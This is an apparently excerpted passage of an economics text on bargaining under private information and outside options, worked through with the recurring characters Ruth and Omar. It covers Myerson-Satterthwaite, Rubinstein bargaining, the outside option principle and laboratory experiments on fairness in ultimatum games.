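Insurance shows how much timing can matter. Suppose Ruth has 100 and a flood would cost her 64. She dislikes risk, and her utility is the square root of what she ends up with. Half of the houses in her area have a 10% chance of flooding and the other half have a 40% chance, but nobody yet knows which are which, so her chance of a flood is 25%. Without insurance, her expected utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, which is what she would get from having 81 for certain. She would therefore pay up to 19 for full cover. An insurer that charges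 her 17 would expect to pay out 16, so both sides gain.

Now suppose a survey tells each owner privately which kind of house they have. If Ruth's house has the lower risk, full cover is worth at most about 7.8 to her, and she should turn down the policy at 17. If it has the higher risk, she would pay up to about 29.4. Only high-risk owners still buy at 17, and the insurer expects to pay out 25.6 on each, so it has to raise its price or stop selling. Low-risk owners end up without a policy they would have been glad to buy before the survey.

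After a year without a flood, Ruth is 17 worse off than if she had never bought the policy. Buying it may still have been the right decision. If people refused every contract that might turn out worse than staying out, nobody would buy insurance.

So Ruth should decide using whatever information she has at the time. Before the survey, she should buy the policy. If the survey shows a low risk and she hasn't bought it yet, she should not buy it at that price. These decisions don't conflict, because she makes them with different information.

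### Why informed traders miss good deals

Private information can also prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. Suppose Omar owns a painting that Ruth may want to buy. Each knows what it is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any bargaining procedure could meet three requirements in this situation:

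- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each trader, knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- No outsider contributes money.

They proved that no procedure can meet all three if the ranges of possible values overlap and each trader's value could lie anywhere in its range. Their participation condition applies at the interim stage, so a trader can lose in some cases as long as they expect to gain on average.

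The result covers haggling, auctions and every other procedure because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a broker could ask the traders for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither trader could gain by lying to the broker, because lying would have the same effect as acting on a false value in the original procedure, and no trader gains from that in an equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore needed to consider only procedures in which a broker asks for values and honesty is an equilibrium.

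An example shows why the requirements conflict. Ruth's and Omar's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ruth's value is higher than Omar's half the time, and when it is, the average gap is 1/3. If they always traded in these cases, their expected total gain would be 1/6.

Suppose the painting is worth 0.8 to Ruth. If she acted as if it were worth 0.7, she would get it 70% of the time, on the same terms as a buyer whose value really was 0.7, and each time it would be worth 0.1 more to her than to that buyer. For honesty to be at least as good for her, her expected gain from being honest must be at least 0.07 higher than that buyer's.

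Repeating the comparison with smaller and smaller steps shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain v²/2 more than a buyer with value 0, which averages 1/6. The same reasoning applies to Omar, who could act as if the painting were worth more to him than it is, so he must also get 1/6 on average. Together the traders need 1/3, but trading produces only 1/6.

An outsider could cover the missing 1/6, but that subsidy would be as large as the whole expected gain from trade. Without the subsidy, the traders least likely to trade would have to pay. These include a buyer who values the painting at 0 and a seller who values it at 1. Each would expect to lose by taking part, so each would refuse.

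A procedure that respects these refusals has to give up some worthwhile sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best one in this case transfers the object only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. If g is the gap between the values, the expected gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, taken from g = 1/4 to g = 1, which is 9/64.

The expected gains from trade are about 0.141, compared with 0.167 under full efficiency. The traders miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the missed sales have small gaps between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

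A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied achieves this result. The buyer and seller each write down a price. If the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the painting is worth 0.4 to Omar and 0.6 to Ruth, he asks for about 0.52 and she offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although a sale would have produced a gain of 0.2.

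In this equilibrium, Ruth never pays more than the painting is worth to her and Omar never sells it for less than it is worth to him. Requiring that nobody lose ex post would therefore not reduce the gains further, but in the insurance example it would rule out the whole contract.

The impossibility has exceptions. If the buyer's value is certain to be above the seller's, a fixed price between their ranges of possible values works. A fixed price also works in an example from the paper with only a few possible values, where the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several studies showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Many important negotiations have only two sides, however, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*,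 studies the problem for negotiations over several assets at once, such as those over patent portfolios.

### Committing before the values are known

Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had found procedures that were fully efficient without a subsidy. In those procedures, a trader who already knew their own value might expect to do worse than with no trade. Such a trader would refuse to take part if they could, but might have agreed to the procedure before learning their value.

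One contract of this kind works as follows when both values are uniform between 0 and 1. Ruth and Omar sign it before either knows what the painting is worth to them. Later, each reports a value, and the painting goes to whoever reports the higher one. Whether or not it changes hands, Ruth pays Omar

1/4 + (r² − s²)/2,

where r is her report and s is his. If the result is negative, he pays her.

If Omar is honest and Ruth reports a value of r, she gets the painting with probability r and expects to pay r²/2 + 1/12. If the painting is worth v to her, her expected gain is vr − r²/2 − 1/12, which is highest when r = v, so she does best by being honest. A similar calculation shows that Omar does too. They trade whenever Ruth values the painting more than Omar does, and when they sign, each expects to gain 1/12, or about 0.083. In the game with written prices, each would expect only about 0.070.

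The table compares these arrangements with a fixed price of 1/2, at which the painting is sold only if both agree.

| Arrangement | When the painting is sold | Can an informed trader refuse? | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Omar's value is below 1/2 and Ruth's is above it | Yes | 1/8 |
| Each writes down a price | Ruth's value is at least 1/4 higher | Yes | 9/64 |
| Contract signed before values are known | Ruth's value is higher | No | 1/6 |

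Suppose Ruth signs the contract and then learns that the painting is worth only 0.2 to her. She now expects to lose about 0.06. She expects a loss whenever her value is below about 0.41, and Omar expects one whenever his value is above about 0.59. Ruth was still right to sign, because at that point she expected to gain 1/12 and could get that gain only by giving up the right to leave later.

If a court would enforce the contract, Ruth can no longer stay out, and she should compare taking part with the cost of breaking the contract. If nobody would enforce it, she should leave, and Omar would leave too if he learned that his value was high. The contract would then fail much as the insurance did after the survey. The contract also depends on both of them being uninformed when they sign. If Ruth already suspected that she would dislike the painting, she would have less reason to sign, and if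 Omar seemed eager, she might wonder what he knew.

### The rule that survives

The original argument told Ruth to reject any outcome below zero. Without its four premises, a conditional rule remains. An agent that is still free to refuse should reject a proposal if

E[u | accept, I] < E[u | refuse, I],

where E[u] is the agent's expected utility and I is what it knows when it decides. Each side of the comparison includes the later effects of the choice and what other people are likely to do in response to it. If the proposal would take away a right to refuse later, the value of that right counts as part of what the agent gives up by accepting.

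If the agent sets zero at the value of refusing, it should reject every negative outcome. On the scale used in the examples, Ruth should accept −7 for the damaged hall and the loss of 2 on Omar's first order because refusing would be worse, but she should reject a gain of 3 if she can get 4 elsewhere. When she can't predict how others will respond to a refusal, she can safely reject any proposal whose expected value is below the maximin value of refusing.

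The rule compares utilities, not sums of money. If Ruth cares about fairness, an unfair offer could be worse for her than refusing, even if it pays more.

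## How an outside option changes the agreed division

The participation condition rules out any deal that gives Ruth less than the 4 she can get elsewhere, but it leaves many ways to divide the 10. Economists have used two rules to predict which division the players will choose. The rules differ on whether an outside offer raises Ruth's share when she would never take it.

### Two rules for dividing 10

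The split-the-difference rule gives each player their outside option plus half the surplus. It is the Nash solution with the outside options as the disagreement point. The deal-me-out rule divides the total equally unless that gives someone less than their outside option. In that case, that player gets their outside option and the other player gets the rest.

The table applies both rules to Ruth and Omar when Omar has no other offer. Ruth's share comes first.

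| Ruth's outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| 4 | 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| 6 | 8 and 2 | 6 and 4 |

Under split-the-difference, every extra unit that Ruth could get elsewhere adds half a unit to her share. Under deal-me-out, her option doesn't affect her share until it reaches 5, and after that her share rises one for one. When her option is 6, the surplus is 4, and under deal-me-out Omar gets all of it, so Ruth gets only the 6 she could have had by leaving.

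### Deriving deal-me-out from alternating offers

Deal-me-out follows from a model of bargaining that Rubinstein published in 1982. Omar makes an offer. If Ruth rejects it, she makes an offer in the next round, and they take turns until one of them accepts. Both are impatient, so a payoff one round later is worth d times as much, where d is between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, getting 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

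Suppose first that neither player can leave, and let x be the proposer's share of the total. A responder who rejects will get x in the next round, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore has to offer dx and keeps 1 − dx. Setting x = 1 − dx gives x = 1/(1 + d), which leaves d/(1 + d) for the responder. If d is 0.9, Omar gets 5.26 and Ruth gets 4.74. As d approaches 1, both shares approach 5.

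This calculation assumes that the proposer gets the same share in every round. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, presents an argument by Shaked and Sutton that does not need this assumption. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder who waits can expect at least dm and at most dM, so M is at most 1 − dm and m is at least 1 − dM. Therefore M − m is at most d(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal.

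Now suppose Ruth can also leave after rejecting an offer, and leaving would give her 4. The agreement is the same as if she had no option. If Omar offers 4.74 and she rejects it, she can get 5.26 by staying for another round, which is worth 4.74 to her now and is better than the 4 she would get by leaving. Omar can therefore ignore a threat to leave unless he offers her 7.

If her outside option is 6, she would rather leave than wait, so Omar has to offer her 6, but no more. If she rejected 6 and stayed, she could get 6.4 in the next round, because Omar would then accept 3.6 rather than wait to get 4. But 6.4 one round later is worth only 5.76 now. In general, as Osborne explains in his lecture notes, the responder gets the larger of d/(1 + d) and the outside option, both measured as shares of the total. As d approaches 1, this rule becomes deal-me-out.

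Economists call this result the outside option principle. In the earlier example of Aruna's house, worth £50,000 to her and £70,000 to Mohan, the two should agree on about £60,000 if they are equally patient and there is little delay between offers. A fixed bid of £55,000 from another buyer should not affect the price, but a bid of £65,000 should raise it to £65,000.

The equal split comes from equal patience. In Osborne's general formula, the first proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the proposer's discount factor and d₂ the responder's. If Omar proposes first and his discount factor is 0.95 while Ruth's is 0.9, she gets only 3.1 without an outside option. An option of 4 would raise her share to 4. Whether an outside option matters depends on what the player would get without it, which may not be half.

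### When split-the-difference is right

Ruth's option of 4 is irrelevant in this model because she gets it only if she chooses to leave, and she would not. An alternative that she receives without choosing to leave has a different effect.

Suppose neither player is impatient, but after every rejection there is a 10% chance that some outside event ends the talks. If the talks end this way, Ruth gets 4 and Omar gets nothing. When Ruth makes the offer, she gets 7.16. If she rejects an offer from Omar, she has a 90% chance of getting 7.16 and a 10% chance of getting 4, which is worth 6.84 on average, so Omar has to offer her that much. She would never choose to end the talks for 4, but the 4 still makes rejection less risky for her.

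The next table compares the two situations. When Ruth has no alternative, they give the same result, because a rejection loses 10% of the total in both.

| Ruth's alternative | Her share if she decides whether to leave | Her share if chance ends the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 6.84 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 7.89 |

As the chance of a breakdown after each rejection becomes very small, the figures in the last column approach the split-the-difference shares of 5, 7 and 8.

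Payoffs that the players receive during the dispute work in the same way. Suppose Ruth has temporary work that pays 0.4 each round until she and Omar agree. If d is 0.9, this income would be worth 4 in total if they never agreed. If she rejects an offer, she gets 0.4 now plus 0.9 times what she gets in the next round. This is the same calculation as for a 10% risk of breakdown, so she again gets 6.84.

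*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, by Binmore and colleagues, studies two models that need different disagreement points. If the players want to agree because they are impatient, the disagreement point should be what they get while they are still bargaining. If they want to agree because the talks might break down, it should be what they get after a breakdown. The disagreement point therefore includes strike pay in the first model and, in the second, what the players would get if another buyer appeared and ended the talks. It usually excludes a job offer that a worker could accept at any time but would not.

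### When a player is free to leave

In the derivation of deal-me-out, a player can leave only after rejecting an offer. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore and colleagues defend this as a description of face-to-face bargaining, where the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. They contrast it with quick deals over the telephone, where someone can make an offer and hang up if the answer is no. Shaked found several equilibria in a model of this kind, and the responder believes that an offer is final in only some of them.

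Cunyat describes a model by Ponsatí and Sákovics in which both players can leave after any rejection. Suppose each has an option of 1, which is irrelevant under the outside option principle. Omar offers Ruth 1 and says that he will leave if she refuses. If he stayed, she could make the same threat in the next round and give him only 1, which is worth 0.9 to him now. Leaving at once gives him 1, so his threat is believable, and Ruth accepts. But if neither expects the other to leave, they again agree on 5.26 and 4.74, and leaving for 1 would be a mistake. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the theory no longer predicts a single division.

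The right to leave can also matter when leaving is worth no more than having no deal. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *The Bargaining Trap*, studied bargainers who pay a fixed cost for each round and can stop only by agreeing. Suppose Omar is selling something worth nothing to him and 10 to Ruth. Each round costs him 0.1 and her 0.2, and the rules allow any price up to 15. In the only equilibrium, Omar asks for 15 and Ruth accepts, though this leaves her 5 worse off than if they had not traded. If she refused, the best she could do in the next round would be to buy at 14.9, and the cost of that round would bring her loss to 5.1.

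If Ruth and Omar have equal haggling costs, in some equilibria they argue for so long that both end up worse off than with no trade. Schweighofer-Kodritsch shows that letting a responder walk away prevents such losses. In the example, Omar then asks for 10 and Ruth gets 0. This fits the outside option principle, since an option worth 0 is better than the −5 she would get without it.

### The 1989 experiment

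Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the two rules in *An outside option experiment*. Pairs of subjects bargained over £7 by alternating offers, and the money shrank by 10% after each round without agreement. The player who responded to the first offer had an outside option of £0, £2 or £4. The rules predict these shares for that player when delay costs little:

| Outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
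|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.50 | £3.50 |
| £2 | £4.50 | £3.50 |
| £4 | £5.50 | £4.00 |

With money shrinking by 10% a round, the exact strategic prediction for the first two rows is £3.32 instead of £3.50. An option of £2 should make no difference, because a player would get more than £2 by staying.

Binmore and colleagues report that the strategic prediction performed well compared with split-the-difference. This is evidence against using outside options as disagreement payoffs, but weaker evidence that the subjects reasoned about empty threats. People who liked equal splits would also have agreed on £3.50 when the option was £0 or £2. The two explanations make different predictions when the option is £4, since an equal split would then give the responder 50p less than leaving.

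### Bargaining without fixed rules

Most negotiations have no fixed order of offers. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo bargain this way. The participants, nearly all students, played chicken farm owners. In each round, each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and they could chat, make and withdraw proposals, or quit. If they did not agree, each received a preset number of hens. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid and how heavily the eggs were taxed, so an equal split of hens did not always give an equal split of money. The experiment used 12 such situations.

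Navarro and Veszteg found that the most frequent agreement gave both players the same amount of money. The deal-me-out division was a close second, and that rule's predictions were, on average, the closest to the actual agreements. The Nash solution predicted them poorly. The results were similar in the two cities.

In 5 of the 12 situations, an equal division of the money gave one player less than that player would have got without an agreement. A significant fraction of pairs still chose it, with players giving up as much as 44% of their no-deal payoff. Equal division was rare where a player would have had to give up 62% or more. The experiment had no situations between these two figures, so it does not show how large a loss most people would accept. If Ruth had an outside option of 6 and accepted 5, she would give up only 17% of it.

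These agreements conflict with both split-the-difference and deal-me-out, which never give anyone less than the no-deal payoff. They also suggest a different reason why deal-me-out predicts well. Many people seem to start from an equal division and move away from it only when it would leave one of them too far below the no-deal payoff. Deal-me-out also starts from an equal division, but adjusts it whenever either person would get less than the no-deal payoff.

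Anbarci and Feltovich measured how strongly people respond to no-deal payoffs. Subjects earned these payoffs by doing a simple, repetitive task, which the researchers thought would make them more willing to use a strong bargaining position. Some pairs then bargained freely within a time limit. Others played the Nash demand game, in which each player demands an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the two demands add up to more than the sum being divided, both players receive their no-deal payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one player's no-deal payoff was more than half of that sum.

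Anbarci and Feltovich added the sizes of two effects on a player's share, one from the player's own no-deal payoff and one from the other player's. Split-the-difference predicts a total of 1, half from each effect, while deal-me-out predicts 0 as long as neither payoff is more than half the money.

Subjects' responses fell between the predictions of deal-me-out and split-the-difference. When neither player could get more than half without a deal, the response was far below 1 in the demand game and higher, but still below 1, in free bargaining. When one player could get more than half, subjects responded more in both games, and in free bargaining the response was about as large as split-the-difference predicts. This last result does not count against deal-me-out, which also predicts a total response of 1 once one option is above half, all of it from the favoured player's own payoff.

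The demand game probably leads people towards equal splits because they have to guess each other's demands, and half is the easiest amount to guess. In both games, players received the no-deal payoffs automatically if they failed to agree, so the strategic argument for ignoring a small outside option applies less directly than in the 1989 experiment. Standard theory favours split-the-difference under these rules, but people still made too little use of their no-deal payoffs.

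### When the outside option is another negotiation

So far, Ruth has known what she could get elsewhere. Often a player's alternative is to bargain with somebody else, and its value depends on how that negotiation would go. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) studied a seller with one object and two possible buyers. In each round, the seller chooses a buyer to bargain with, and either the seller or that buyer, picked at random, proposes a price. If the other refuses, the seller chooses a buyer again.

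Suppose Ruth is selling an object that is worth nothing to her, 10 to Omar and 6 to another buyer, Nadia. Consider first an equilibrium in which earlier failures do not affect how anyone behaves. As the players become very patient, Ruth almost always sells to Omar, at a price close to 6. If the object were worth only 4 to Nadia, the price would be close to 5. These are the deal-me-out prices for options of 6 and 4. In the first case, the probability that Ruth approaches Nadia shrinks towards zero, but it is still enough to raise Omar's price from 5 to 6.

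Abreu and Manea prove that if behaviour can depend on what happened before, the expected price can be anything from 5 to 10, whether Nadia values the object at 4 or at 6.

A price below 6 is possible when everyone expects Ruth to go back to the same buyer after a failed round. Omar can then refuse a high price without much risk of losing the object to Nadia, so the two buyers hardly compete.

A price close to 10 is possible when everyone expects that, if Omar refuses, Ruth will spend many rounds in fruitless talks with Nadia before returning to him. Omar would rather pay a high price now than wait that long. Ruth is willing to carry out the delay because, if she went back to him early, everyone would switch to an equilibrium with a lower price.

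Abreu and Manea restore the original prediction by adding two conditions. First, when talks with one buyer fail, a later sale to that buyer must not become dramatically more likely relative to a sale to the other buyer. Second, the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Both conditions seem reasonable in many markets, but the first could fail where a seller habitually returns to a favourite customer. The prediction therefore depends on what buyers expect the seller to do after a refusal, as well as on how much they value the object.

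The range of prices is narrower if chance decides which buyer Ruth meets. If Nadia values the object at 4, the price is close to 5 in every equilibrium. If she values it at 6, the price can still be as high as 10 but cannot fall below 5.5. Abreu and Manea construct one equilibrium with a price of about 5.8, so Ruth may still get slightly less than Nadia's value.

### Outside options and feigned stubbornness

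In the models above, an outside option below a player's normal share has no effect as long as only a responder can leave, but it can have one when some bargainers are stubborn. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) begins with a model by Abreu and Gul in which a few people always demand a fixed, large share and never accept less. Other bargainers have a reason to imitate them. If Omar demands 7 and Ruth thinks he might be one of these people, she may give in. But she may also be pretending to be stubborn herself, so the two can hold out against each other while the value of an agreement falls.

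Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002 that an outside option can remove a bargainer's reason to pretend to be stubborn. Suppose each player can leave and get 3.33. Someone who demands 7 offers only 3, so a player who believes the demand is final will leave. If Omar pretends to be stubborn, Ruth leaves and he gets 3.33, which is less than a normal agreement would have given him. He therefore doesn't pretend, and two ordinary bargainers agree at once. The option has this effect even though 3.33 is well below the 4.74 that a responder would get if nobody were stubborn.

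Heggedal and colleagues tested the effect of an outside option using alternating offers over a sum that shrank by 10% a round. In some treatments, subjects knew they might be bargaining with a computer player that always demanded 70% of the money. In some treatments, they could also leave, which gave each player a third of the money.

The outside option sharply reduced both imitation and delay when there were computer players, as the theory predicts. Without computer players, it reduced delay but had no detectable effect on imitation. Some human subjects were stubborn in these treatments too, but the others had no shared idea of how many stubborn subjects there were or what they would demand. The theory assumes that everyone knows both, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

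The outside option also did not make bargaining more efficient overall. Subjects left more often than the theory predicts, and some turned down unequal offers that would have paid them more than leaving. Each departure wasted a third of the money, and these losses cancelled the benefit of faster agreements. Heggedal and colleagues attribute much of this to a dislike of unfair offers, which also affects ultimatum games with outside options.

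### A buyer's right to leave when her value is private

An outside option might even hurt the person who has it. *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) compares two theories about a seller who makes repeated offers to a buyer without knowing what the object is worth to her.

Suppose Omar is selling Ruth an object that is worth nothing to him. Her value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10, and only she knows what it is. If he could make only one offer, he would ask for 5. Ruth would accept five times out of eight, so he would make about 3.1 on average.

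Without an outside option, Ruth can refuse and wait. A refusal suggests to Omar that her value is low, so he lowers his price. Economists call this negative selection because the buyers who remain have lower values. But if Ruth expects the price to fall, she has a reason to wait even if her value is high, so Omar has to start with a lower price to sell at all. When delay matters very little to them, he charges about 2 from the start. This result is called the Coase conjecture.

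Board and Pycia showed in 2014 that even a tiny outside option reverses the result. Suppose Ruth can leave at any time and get 0.1. Consider the lowest-value buyer who might still be bargaining. Omar has no reason to offer her a price that leaves her with more than 0.1, so she gains nothing by waiting and leaves at once. The buyer with the next-lowest value is then in the same position, and so on. Low-value buyers therefore leave first, which is called positive selection. In equilibrium, no buyer who refuses the first price waits for a better one, so Omar has no reason to lower it. He can charge about 5, as if he could make only one offer. A buyer who values the object at 9 would pay 5 instead of 2 because she was free to leave.

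If this theory were right, a regulator could protect buyers by taking away their alternatives. Chang and colleagues tested it in a laboratory with one treatment without an outside option and two with outside options of slightly different sizes. The size of the option made little difference, so they combined the two treatments that had one.

Sellers made substantially more profit when buyers had no outside option, the reverse of the prediction, and their first price was also higher on average. Buyers with low values tended to leave immediately, as Board and Pycia's argument requires. But more than 15% of buyers who had an outside option rejected the price and stayed. Sellers then cut their prices by much more than the theory allows, so waiting was often the right choice.

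The sellers' beliefs help explain the price cuts. After each rejection, Chang and colleagues asked sellers for the lowest value they thought the buyer might have. Many named values so low that a buyer with that value would have done best to leave immediately, whatever the seller planned to charge. These sellers were apparently unsure that low-value buyers had left, so they lowered their prices to attract them.

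Chang and colleagues also ran a version in which the seller made only one offer. On average, sellers asked for about the most profitable price, and most buyers accepted whenever accepting paid them more. Poor pricing and a dislike of unfair offers are therefore unlikely to explain the main result. A more plausible explanation is that the argument holds only if every buyer and seller follows a long chain of reasoning and trusts that the others have followed it too. In Chang and colleagues' model, the chain breaks if even a very small share of buyers hope for a lower price and sellers also make small mistakes. Other buyers then have a reason to wait, and prices fall over time even though everyone is free to leave.

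## Fair offers in ultimatum games with outside options

Outside options can also change which offers people consider fair. In the standard ultimatum game, half the money is the obvious fair offer. When a refusal pays one player more than the other, they may disagree about what is fair.

### Three standards of fairness

Suppose Omar proposes how to divide 10 with Ruth. If she refuses, he gets 1 and she gets 4. There are at least three ways to work out a fair division:

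- Equal shares of the total give Ruth and Omar 5 each.
- Equal shares of the surplus give each of them their outside option plus 2.5, because an agreement yields 5 more than a refusal. Ruth gets 6.5 and Omar gets 3.5, as under the split-the-difference rule.
- Shares in proportion to outside options give Ruth 8 and Omar 2, because her option is four times as large as his.

The table compares some possible offers with what each standard would give Ruth.

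| Omar's offer to Ruth | Equal shares of the total | Equal shares of the surplus | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 too low | 2 too low | 3.5 too low |
| 5 | Fair | 1.5 too low | 3 too low |
| 6 | 1 too high | 0.5 too low | 2 too low |
| 6.5 | 1.5 too high | Fair | 1.5 too low |
| 8 | 3 too high | 1.5 too high | Fair |

If Ruth cared only about money, she would accept anything above 4. An offer of 4.5 would therefore benefit both of them, although it is unfair to her by all three standards.

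Someone who favours equal shares of the total can argue that Ruth's other opportunities are irrelevant to how the 10 is divided. Someone who favours equal shares of the surplus can reply that Ruth already has her 4, so only the extra 5 is open to division. Proportional shares treat each person's outside option as a measure of what they deserve. This standard has a technical weakness, because its result depends on whether the players include money they would receive either way. Suppose an experimenter also pays each of them 5 for turning up. If they include this money, the total is 20 and their options are 9 and 6, so Ruth gets 12. Subtracting the fee leaves her with 7 of the original 10, instead of 8. By the same calculation, equal shares of the total still give her 5, and equal shares of the surplus still give her 6.5.

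If the outside options were reversed, with 4 for Omar and 1 for Ruth, the standards would give her 5, 3.5 and 2. So the player with the better option does best under proportional shares, and the player with the worse option does best under equal shares of the total. If each sincerely believes in the standard that favours them, Omar may make an offer he considers fair and Ruth may refuse it as unfair.

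### What people offer and demand

*Asymmetric Outside Options in Ultimatum Bargaining* reports an experiment that Kohnz ran with Heike Hennig-Schmidt in Bonn in 2004. There were 40 proposers and 40 responders, and each pair divided 22 tokens in 11 situations with different outside options. In each situation, the proposer chose a division and the responder stated the smallest amount they would accept. The situations came in random order, and nobody learned their partner's choices until the end. In half of the pairs the responder nearly always had the larger outside option, and in the other half the proposer did.

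The table shows some of the results. An equal share of the total was always 11 tokens. The rejection rates come from matching every offer in a group with every demand.

| Proposer's option | Responder's option | Responder's share if they split the surplus equally | Average offer | Average minimum demand | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 46% |
| 0 | 16 | 19 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 44% |
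| 8 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 62% |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 68% |
| 16 | 0 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 57% |

When neither player had an outside option, the average minimum demand was about 10 tokens in both groups. It rose by about 6 tokens as the responder's option rose to 16, and fell by about 5 as the proposer's option rose to 16. Small options had little effect on average offers and demands, but they made equal splits less common, especially when the proposer had the option.

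Rejections became more likely as the gap between the players' outside options grew, whichever player had the larger one. The increase was clearest when the proposer did. In that group, the rejection rate was 23% when neither player had an outside option and at least 50% whenever only the proposer had one.

The offers look self-serving. Proposers with a large outside option offered roughly an equal share of the surplus, while those facing a responder with a large outside option offered several tokens less than an equal share. But these were different people, and as Kohnz acknowledges, the experiment cannot show that a biased sense of fairness caused the rejections. Responders may also accept offers they consider too low, so their minimum demands are not necessarily what they consider fair.

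Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2013) provide more direct evidence in *Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options*, because they observed the same people under different outside options. Proposers switched between the three standards and tended to use the one that would pay them most. Responders showed a similar pattern, which led to frequent rejections. But the three standards together matched only 43% of offers, so self-serving fairness is only part of the explanation.

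Proposers' offers also depended on the situations they had faced earlier. In the Bonn experiment, proposers who usually faced a stronger responder offered 8.1 tokens when neither player had an outside option, while proposers in the other group offered 10.1. The first group's offers were about 3 tokens lower when this situation came late in the sequence. Kohnz suggests that these proposers were taking advantage of a rare chance to bargain on equal terms. None of the three standards allows for this, because each depends only on the current options.

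Responders do not always accept less when the proposer has an outside option. Kohnz describes a 2004 experiment by Buchan, Croson and Johnson in which some proposers had an outside option worth 20% of the money. In both the United States and Japan, these proposers offered about 5 percentage points less than those without one. American responders lowered their average minimum demand from 38% to 33%, but Japanese responders raised theirs from 39% to 44%.

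### Offers to two responders at once

In the experiments in *Outside Options and Social Comparison in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Knez and Camerer, 1995), each proposer made simultaneous offers to two responders, dividing a separate $10 with each. One responder would get $2 after refusing, and the other $4. The proposer's outside option was $3, according to Kohnz, who also reports the average offers and demands.

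| | Responder with $2 | Responder with $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the total | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Equal share of the surplus | $4.50 | $5.50 |
| Proportional share | $4.00 | $5.71 |
| Average offer | $3.80 | $4.25 |
| Average minimum demand | $4.27 | $4.96 |

The average offer to each responder was lower than any of the standards would give. Responders kept rejecting around half of the offers over five rounds, so experience did not make the players' expectations converge.

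Knez and Camerer suggest that outside options led players to interpret the amount being divided "egocentrically". For example, a responder with an outside option of $4 might subtract only that from the $10 and treat the remaining $6 as the money to share. She would then expect $4 plus $3, or $7. A proposer who subtracted only his own $3 option would expect to keep $6.50, so together they would expect $13.50 from the $10.

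The high rejection rate may also have a simpler cause. A responder who turns down $4.25 to get $4 gives up only 25 cents, so refusing is a cheap way to express annoyance. The Bonn results suggest this matters. When both players had an outside option of 6 tokens, neither had an advantage, yet the rejection rates in the two groups were 46% and 37%, compared with 37% and 23% when there were no outside options.

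Some responders in the three-player games also knew what the proposer was offering the other responder. About half of them demanded more for themselves when that offer was higher. So if one responder's outside option leads the proposer to offer them more, the other responder may demand more too.

### Why inequity aversion predicts poorly

The Fehr and Schmidt model compares the amounts that players end up with, so its fair outcome is always an equal split of the total. In the example with options of 1 and 4, suppose Ruth loses 0.4 for each unit she is behind Omar and 0.2 for each unit she is ahead. Refusing is worth 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4 to her. An offer of s below 5 is worth s − 0.4(10 − 2s), so she accepts anything above about 4.1.

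The model correctly predicts some of the average behaviour in Bonn. It predicts that responders will demand more when their own option rises, but by less than the full increase, and that in games like those in Bonn they will demand less when the proposer's option rises.

But in this model Ruth never refuses 5, however much she dislikes inequality, because refusing would give her less money and create a gap that the equal split avoids. Nor would any other responder refuse an equal split if their outside option is less than half the total. In Bonn, responders with an option of 8 out of 22 demanded at least 11.6 on average, so some of them must have demanded more than half. The model also doesn't explain why rejections became more common as the gap between the options grew. Offers can fail in the model because proposers don't know how much responders dislike inequality, but Kohnz points out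 that a larger gap should not make these failures more common.

Kohnz's own model keeps the dislike of unfairness but lets people disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ruth judges fairness by how much each person gains over their outside option. If she accepts 5, she gains 1 and Omar gains 4, so she is behind by 3 and her utility is 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 3.8. Refusing gives her 4 with no gap in gains, so she refuses. If Omar compares total amounts and assumes that Ruth does too, he will think 5 is a generous offer and be surprised when she refuses it. If he understood her standard, he would offer her about 5.2, which she would accept, and he would keep about 4.8 instead of getting his outside option of 1.

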